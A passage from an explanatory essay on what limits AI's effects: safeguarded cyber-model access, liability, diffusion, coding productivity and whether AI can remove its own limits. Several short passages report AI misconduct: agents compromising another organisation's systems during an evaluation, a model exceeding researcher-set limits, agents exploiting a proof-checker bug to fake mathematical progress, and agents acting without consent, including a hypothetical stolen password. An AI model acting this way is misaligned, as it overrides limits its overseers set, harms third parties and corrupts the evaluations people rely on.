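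OpenAI has divided access to GPT-6 Astra in a similar way. It first gave the model's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers, with plans to extend them to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. According to Fortune (2026), the testers included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, though OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

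Removing a safeguard doesn't always make much difference, because a model's training can also lead it to refuse. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the general version of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's earlier model, responded to 1.5% of advanced cybersecurity requests. The Daybreak Blue version, which lacked the outer cyber guardrails, responded to 2%, and a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, responded to 95%. The outer guardrails were barely needed for these requests, presumably because Sol would have refused anyway. Opus 5.5, by contrast, carried out most of the work once Anthropic removed the blocks.

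The restricted version is sometimes a different model. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a few vetted customers, with access for others to follow, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* describes it as a version of Astra trained for authorised security research. Its abilities may therefore differ from Astra's because of both the rules and the extra training, whereas Fable and Mythos differ only in the rules.

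OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the limits that researchers set for it. Without its usual safety instructions, the model exceeded them in 0.07% of graded runs, down from 5.51% for its predecessor. The remaining violations help explain why OpenAI adds monitoring and by default accepts API requests only from approved networks.

### Liability, licences and data

Even when a system has every technical permission it needs, the law may discourage an organisation from using it, for example by making the organisation liable for its mistakes. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for incorrect advice about refunds from the chatbot on its website, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A company that expects to pay for a system's mistakes has to weigh them against what the system saves. Suppose a system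 saves €10 per case but makes one €50,000 mistake in every 2,000 cases. The mistakes cost €25 per case on average, so the company loses money even though the system is right 99.95% of the time.

Liability can also favour automation. If people made the same mistake twice as often as the system, the company would have a good reason to automate, although a person's error might still be easier to defend in court.

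Some professions require a licence, and passing the medical exams doesn't give a model one. Where the law reserves a diagnosis or a prescription for a licensed person, the system can only advise. In radiology, AI advice has spread widely without replacing radiologists. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton once said that people should stop training radiologists, a view he has since withdrawn. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than when Hinton spoke.

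This shows that a hospital can use AI heavily in a specialty and still need more specialists. It doesn't prove that licensing protected radiologists' jobs, because demand for scans may have grown, they do more than interpret images, and the models may not be good enough to work alone.

Access to data often depends on other organisations. A model that could spot an unusual side effect in a million patient records can't do so if privacy law or contracts prevent hospitals from sharing them. A model's supplier may also want data that the customer would rather keep private. Anthropic's programme for security professionals requires data retention so that the company can look for misuse. An organisation whose rules forbid this may be unable to join, unless it already has permission to use Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1 without data retention. Anthropic plans to let eligible companies keep the data in cloud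 storage that they control.

### Does diffusion set the pace?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have built these observations into a general argument known as "AI as normal technology". They say AI's effects on society are limited more by how fast people and institutions adopt it than by how fast models improve.

*AI as Normal Technology* separates invention, innovation and diffusion. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates these stages with law firms. Training a better language model is an invention, building a good legal research tool with it is an innovation, and persuading firms everywhere to use the tool is diffusion. The paper stresses the large gap between models and products, and notes that testing a model doesn't show whether a product is useful. Innovation and diffusion each take additional time. A law firm might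 have to check the tool's answers, retrain its staff, renegotiate its insurance and change how it bills clients, and a better model wouldn't do most of this for the firm.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that policy efforts should concentrate on deployment, because the many steps between capability and impact give people many chances to intervene. They think this would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits on a system's power are, and should be, outside the system.

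Early adoption figures fit the argument. When the US Census Bureau asked businesses whether they used AI to produce goods or services, 3.7% said yes in September 2023, ten months after the release of ChatGPT, and 5.4% in February 2024. But these figures predate coding agents, and they don't distinguish a firm that drafts one advertisement with a chatbot from one that has rebuilt its business around AI.

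Adoption in software has been much faster. By October 2026, GitHub, the main site where programmers share code, had about 1.1 million public files named AGENTS.md and 870,000 named CLAUDE.md, according to *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026). These files contain instructions for coding agents, which became widely available only in early 2025. Programmers could adopt the agents quickly because they already did all their work on computers, needed no licence, and could undo most mistakes.

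oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, disputes the argument part by part, though the essay invites challenges to its own discussion of labour and of how much current models help people. One part of the original thesis is the claim that people and organisations will stay in control, and that controlling AI will make up a growing share of human work. Prospect is much more sympathetic but has doubts about the word "normal".

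Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that risks arise when AI is deployed, "not when it is developed", has become harder to defend. OpenAI's agents compromised another organisation's systems during an evaluation, before any release of the models involved could have made a difference. Sharkey and colleagues had anticipated this problem, arguing that the distinction between training and deployment matters only because systems usually have more affordances after release, and that a system with internet access during training could already be dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that connecting an agent to real computers is a form of deployment. That would save the claim, but it would also mean that regulators who wait for a product launch will sometimes be too late.

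Diffusion and capability also aren't independent. A more reliable model needs less checking, which removes one reason for slow adoption. Once a firm has adopted a tool, it can get the next model as a routine update, without having to be persuaded again.

### More code than software

Software is the best place to look for these bottlenecks because programmers leave detailed records of each stage of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined the public GitHub records of more than 100,000 developers with data on when each began using AI tools. They compared each developer with a similar one in the same week a year earlier, because many developers who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately.

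The table gives the estimated effect of using all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a pull request is a request for other developers to review changes and add them to the project.

| Measure | Output compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
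| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the stages where people still have to review code and decide what to release.

Amdahl's formula shows why one fast stage has a limited effect. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made the argument in 1967 about computers with several processors, but it applies to any job in which only some of the work gets faster:

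overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the stage being sped up, and s is how many times faster that stage becomes. Suppose a release takes 100 hours, with 30 spent on coding and 70 on deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and getting approval.

| Speed of coding | Hours per release | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100 | 1 |
| 2.8 times faster | 80.7 | 1.24 |
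| 10 times faster | 73 | 1.37 |
| 17.3 times faster | 71.7 | 1.39 |
| Instant | 70 | 1.43 |

Even instant coding would raise the number of releases by only 43%. Waiting time in a biology laboratory similarly limits the gains from faster thinking.

The observed 30% increase falls within this range, but that doesn't confirm the assumption that coding takes up 30% of the work. Neither commits nor lines of code measure speed exactly. If coding really became 2.8 times faster, for example, a share of 36% would give the observed result.

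The formula also assumes that the other 70 hours stay the same, and they might not. Suppose 40 of them go to review and testing, and agents halve that time while making coding ten times faster. A release then takes 53 hours, almost twice as fast as before. But if agents speed up only the coding, and the extra code adds 10 hours of review, a release takes 83 hours and the speed-up falls to 1.2.

Demirer and colleagues use a more flexible model, in which the output of each stage combines with human effort at the next. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two at 0.25. If the elasticity were zero, a project would need code and human effort in fixed proportions, and extra code would be useless without extra reviewers. If it were high, code could replace most of the reviewers' work. Because 0.25 is close to zero, even unlimited code would produce only a limited gain.

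These results support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that institutions and people hold back the effects of AI, but they also show that better tools matter. Autocomplete raised releases by 10%, and agents working alongside the programmer raised them by another 20%. Demirer and colleagues expect future gains to depend on whether models write code that needs less review and how widely the tools spread.

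Developers chose when to adopt the tools, so some of the increase may reflect people who were about to start a busy project. Demirer and colleagues matched developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and found no sign that adopters' activity was already growing faster than that of other developers. They cite an experiment in which AI agents made experienced developers 19% less productive, and other studies that found gains of 35 to 40%. Their own data exclude software that companies write for internal use, where much of the benefit could be.

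Another bottleneck may come after release. Since mid-2025, more new apps have appeared in the marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied, which include Apple's and Google's. Yet the total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of these marketplaces, and a larger share of new apps fail to find even a modest audience. The apps may be worse, or people may not have had time to discover them. Better coding agents could improve the apps, but people would still want only a limited number on their phones.

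## Whether a capable system can remove its own limits

AI systems already do some of the engineering that improves AI systems. If they come to do most of it, they might eventually remove the limits described so far. The mathematician I. J. Good made an early version of this argument in 1965. The philosopher Thorstad lists David Chalmers, Nick Bostrom, Ray Solomonoff and Stuart Russell among the later defenders of the closely related "singularity hypothesis".

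### The argument, premise by premise

1. A sufficiently general system can do any intellectual work that human engineers can do.
2. Engineers made the system's chips, training methods, software and sensors, and better ones are possible.
3. The system can therefore design better ones.
4. Someone will build the designs and connect them to the system.
5. The improved system can repeat the process many times before it runs out of useful improvements.

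If all of this holds, present limits only delay the system. Anyone who counts engineering as part of general capability has to accept the first premise. The second premise is false for limits that nobody made, such as the speed of light. Whether the system can get its designs built and repeat the process depends on factories, money, other people and how difficult further research is.

I. J. Good wrote that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, object that an explosion doesn't follow if new ideas get harder to find or some other input runs short.

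A system can also improve without anyone redesigning it. Genewein and colleagues point out that people became more capable mainly through culture and the division of labour, while their genes changed slowly. Similarly, AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, improved by training on games it played against itself, without changes to its basic design.

### What a better design can change

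| Source of the limit | Examples | What a better design can do |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics or physics | No program can decide, for every Turing machine, whether it will print a 0. No signal outruns light. | Find a way to manage without crossing the limit |
| Engineering and cost | Memory bandwidth, missing skills, clumsy grippers | Relax the limit, once someone pays for the design and builds it |
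| Other people's consent | A bank account, a medical licence, a hospital's records | Give people a better reason to agree |

Some limits have more than one source. A transformer can do only a limited number of serial steps in one pass, but engineers chose that architecture and could choose another. Nobody can speed up the light in an optical fibre, but a company can shorten the delay by putting its computer closer to the robot. Power for data centres depends mostly on construction and cost, though a local council can also limit it by refusing planning permission.

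Fixed limits therefore constrain systems less often than a list of them suggests. Chess programs beat every human player, even though no computer will play provably perfect chess by searching every game. Genewein and colleagues add that some logically possible arrangements of matter can't be built with finite space and energy. Nobody has shown that this is true of a better sensor or a faster AI chip.

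### Chollet and Yudkowsky on the bottleneck

François Chollet disputed the argument in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". In a summary quoted by Crivello in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet calls intelligence "situational", because a brain is one part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He thinks the environment, not the brain, currently limits human intelligence. If so, a better brain in the same environment would achieve little more.

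He doubts that a newborn human brain placed in the body of an octopus would survive for more than a few days. He also says that children who grow up outside human society don't develop human intelligence.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered him passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He agrees that nobody solves problems independently of their surroundings, but denies that this makes every intelligence equally specialised. To show why, he compares ways of predicting a coin that may be biased. One rule always gives heads a 73% chance, which is ideal for one particular coin. Another, Laplace's rule of succession, learns from the results:

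chance of heads = (heads so far + 1) ÷ (flips so far + 2)

After four heads in a row, Laplace's rule gives heads a chance of 5/6. After a few hundred flips, it does almost as well as the first rule on the coin that lands heads 73% of the time, and it also adapts to a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. A person is more general still, and would notice a repeating pattern of one head and two tails that Laplace's rule misses. Yudkowsky concludes that some methods work in a much wider range of worlds than others, even if none works in all of them.

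He expects that people at a console could learn to steer an octopus-like robot, just as they learned to fly aeroplanes. He also cites Go. Human players build on centuries of other people's games, but DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero reached a far superhuman level in three days by playing only itself.

Go is a convenient example for Yudkowsky because the game can be simulated entirely on a computer, so the program could play millions of games without waiting for anything outside. The example shows that a machine can sometimes do without accumulated human knowledge, but it doesn't test Chollet's claim about environments that are slow or expensive to explore.

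Another of Yudkowsky's examples partly supports Chollet. Someone in 1517 would not have recognised the design of an air conditioner as a way to cool a house, because nobody yet knew how pressure affects temperature. Greater knowledge can therefore reveal options that others can't foresee. But an inventor in 1517 who had the design would still have needed a compressor, a source of power and metalworkers who could make airtight pipes. Yudkowsky said that he was judging Chollet's arguments, not making the whole case for an intelligence explosion.

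### Drexler's services

The engineer Eric Drexler accepts that AI will accelerate its own development but doubts that this requires any system to improve itself. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) starts from the hypothesis that advances in AI will gradually make it possible to automate every human task. AI research consists of human tasks, so AI will gradually automate it too.

On this account, improvement happens across a whole industry. One service might propose network designs, another write the code and a third test the results, without any of them needing to alter itself. A translation service could draw on extensive knowledge of history and chemistry, but it would have no use for the tools that engineers use to build such services. Keeping development separate from use also has practical advantages, since a company can pool the experience of all its self-driving cars, train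 one new version and test it before release.

Drexler calls the result comprehensive AI services. In his workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler (2019) writes that "Automated service development is general intelligence". The generality comes from being able to produce a new service whenever someone needs one. He thinks limits on time, information and resources rule out a single system that is already competent at everything, however well it learns.

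Replacing a limited system with a more capable one doesn't show that a system can remove its own limits. If a hospital's diagnostic model can't read a new kind of scan, the industry may soon supply another that can, but the old model didn't remove the limit itself. People also decide which services to commission.

Current practice fits Drexler's account fairly well, since companies train models, freeze their weights and release them. One model now translates, writes code and controls robot arms, which makes it broader than most of his examples, though he allows for broad services. His starting hypothesis is the weak point, because anyone who doubts that AI will automate every human task will also doubt that it will automate all of AI research. He also sees little incentive to build open-ended, self-modifying agents, but some people might want one to earn money without supervision.

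### How much AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures on AI's role in building AI. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. A typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic concedes that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a system that could design and develop its own successor without help, and says "We are not there yet". Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic published the figures while preparing to go public, and that it also urged an industry-wide pause in AI development.

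Other measures show smaller gains. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey in which technical workers estimated their own speed-up at 1.4 to 2 times, and an estimate of about 4 times in Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview. They also note that recent models usually beat people who get 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging.

Cunningham and colleagues then ask how large the effect would have to be for progress to keep accelerating with no extra researchers or chips. Their condition is a product of three quantities:

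return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

The return to research is the ratio of the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency to that of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency rises when training a model to a given level takes less computation. Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. The calculation measures capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Doubling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score on the index by about 4.5 points.

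To keep up the pace of progress without more people or chips, each extra point of capability would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. The paper's rough estimate is 9% per point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, doubling the efficiency of algorithms makes research about one and a half times as productive. But ideas get harder to find, so keeping up the pace after each doubling takes twice the effort, and progress would slow down. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough", though the loops seem to be strengthening.

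The paper cites several studies' estimates of how fast algorithms have been improving. Some of these estimates give quite different thresholds when put into the same formula with everything else unchanged.

| Yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times (the paper's choice) | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 7% |

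Under the highest estimate, the present 9% would be enough. But research effort may have grown faster than the paper assumes, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation is therefore weak evidence in either direction. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's nine authors call it "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

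Fast progress alone wouldn't show whether a system can remove its own limits, because the progress may come from hiring and investment. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes measuring how large a further gain each gain leads to, much as epidemiologists use a reproduction number to describe the spread of a disease. If each gain leads to another that is 60% as large, a gain of 10 points is followed by 6, then 3.6, and the total levels off at 25. If each gain leads to a larger one, the gains compound.

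Even compounding gains might not last. For example, AI might get very good at rewriting the low-level programs that run on chips, but if those programs already reach half the chip's maximum speed, they can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, which end when the part AI can improve is no longer the bottleneck.

An acceleration might also be limited to certain kinds of work. A program can quickly check whether new code trains a network faster, so AI could become superhuman at writing such code while improving slowly at work whose results are harder to judge. Such a system would remove some of its limits very quickly but barely reduce others.

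Development time also limits how fast systems can improve. If the first generation of models took a year to develop and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations would fit into two years. But if training and testing can't take less than a month, the fifth generation reaches that minimum and development stops getting faster, although a new generation every month would still be extraordinary. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows mathematically that growth can't run to infinity in a finite time unless the time per generation rapidly approaches zero.

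### Seven frictions

Genewein and colleagues list seven things that could slow progress from human-level AI to a system that outperforms large organisations of experts. They also describe developments that might offset each one.

| Friction | How it could slow progress | What might offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Good training data runs short | Simulations, practice by trial and error, data that models generate |
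| Resources | Chips, energy and investment can't keep growing fast enough | Income from AI, greater efficiency, new construction |
| Method | Large neural networks trained as they are today turn out to be insufficient | Further research, with help from AI |
| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort than the last | Many cheap artificial researchers, better choice of experiments |
| Abstraction | Models trained on human concepts can't form new ones | Learning from direct interaction, large groups of AI systems |
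| Evaluation | Nobody can measure superhuman general ability quickly and reliably | AI that helps to write tests and check answers |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, public opposition or regulation lead people to hold AI back | Commercial and military competition |

The first six mainly concern engineering and cost, and the last concerns consent. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether any of the seven will stop progress or only slow it.

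Chip development shows how research can get harder. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement in computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. If the computing power available to AI, adjusted for better algorithms, grows tenfold each year, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers at the same cost after about 15 months. AI systems have already optimised circuits for production chips.

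But more researchers speed up only the thinking. The time it takes to manufacture and install a new chip limits the gain, as slow laboratory experiments do. AI may also improve the factories, but somebody has to rebuild them before the improvements take effect.

To illustrate the abstraction barrier, Genewein and colleagues imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only pre-Newtonian scientific knowledge. They think it very unlikely that this model could work out general relativity. That seems right, though no person of that period could have done it from books either. People needed telescopes, clocks and centuries of experiments. The example shows that a system needs new observations, which is close to Chollet's point, but it leaves open whether an AI with good instruments could form new concepts.

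The evaluation problem has already appeared in a small experiment in which a group of agents had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a conjecture with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. A company that used the checker's results to train its next model would have rewarded cheating and recorded it as progress in mathematics.

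### A better sensor on paper

The agent in the earlier example sees two sealed bottles through a camera and has to say which is full. If it designs an excellent force sensor but can't buy, build or install one, its camera images stay the same, so it is still right only half the time.

| What has to happen | How the system could help | What it can't supply |
|---|---|---|
| Someone buys the parts | Choose cheaper ones | The money |
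| Someone makes the sensor | Simplify the design | A workshop |
| Someone installs it | Write clear instructions | Hands, and the owner's agreement |
| The harness passes on the readings | Write the software | Permission to run it |
| The model interprets the readings | Work out what they mean | Nothing, if the readings reach it |

A better designer would find most of these steps easier, but design skill alone is enough only for the last. If each of the five steps had an independent 90% chance of success, the plan would work 59% of the time. It would fail if the owner refused, however good the design was.

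A defender of the argument can reply that a capable system would find a way to get help, for example by explaining what the sensor is good for or by earning the money to hire a technician. This is often realistic, because people like buying things that work. Cunningham and colleagues include a similar loop in their model, in which better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for chips and data. But customers and investors still decide whether to pay. AI companies currently depend heavily on investors who expect future returns and could change their minds.

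The system might also act without consent, as some agents did in 2026. But even if it ordered the parts with a stolen password, it would still need someone to assemble and install the sensor.

An AI system that can design an improvement but can't build it alone is in much the same position as a human engineer whose employer won't pay for the sensor she designed, and nobody would call her less intelligent for it. An organisation with engineers, AI systems, factories and money can remove many of its own engineering limits, as companies do every year. The argument that a capable system can remove its own limits is much less convincing for a single deployed AI system, which has only the tools and access that other people give it or fail to keep from it.

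Calling such limits a delay also leaves out how long it lasts. Installing a simple sensor might take two weeks, and building a power station might take several years. An owner who doesn't want the sensor may never agree to it.
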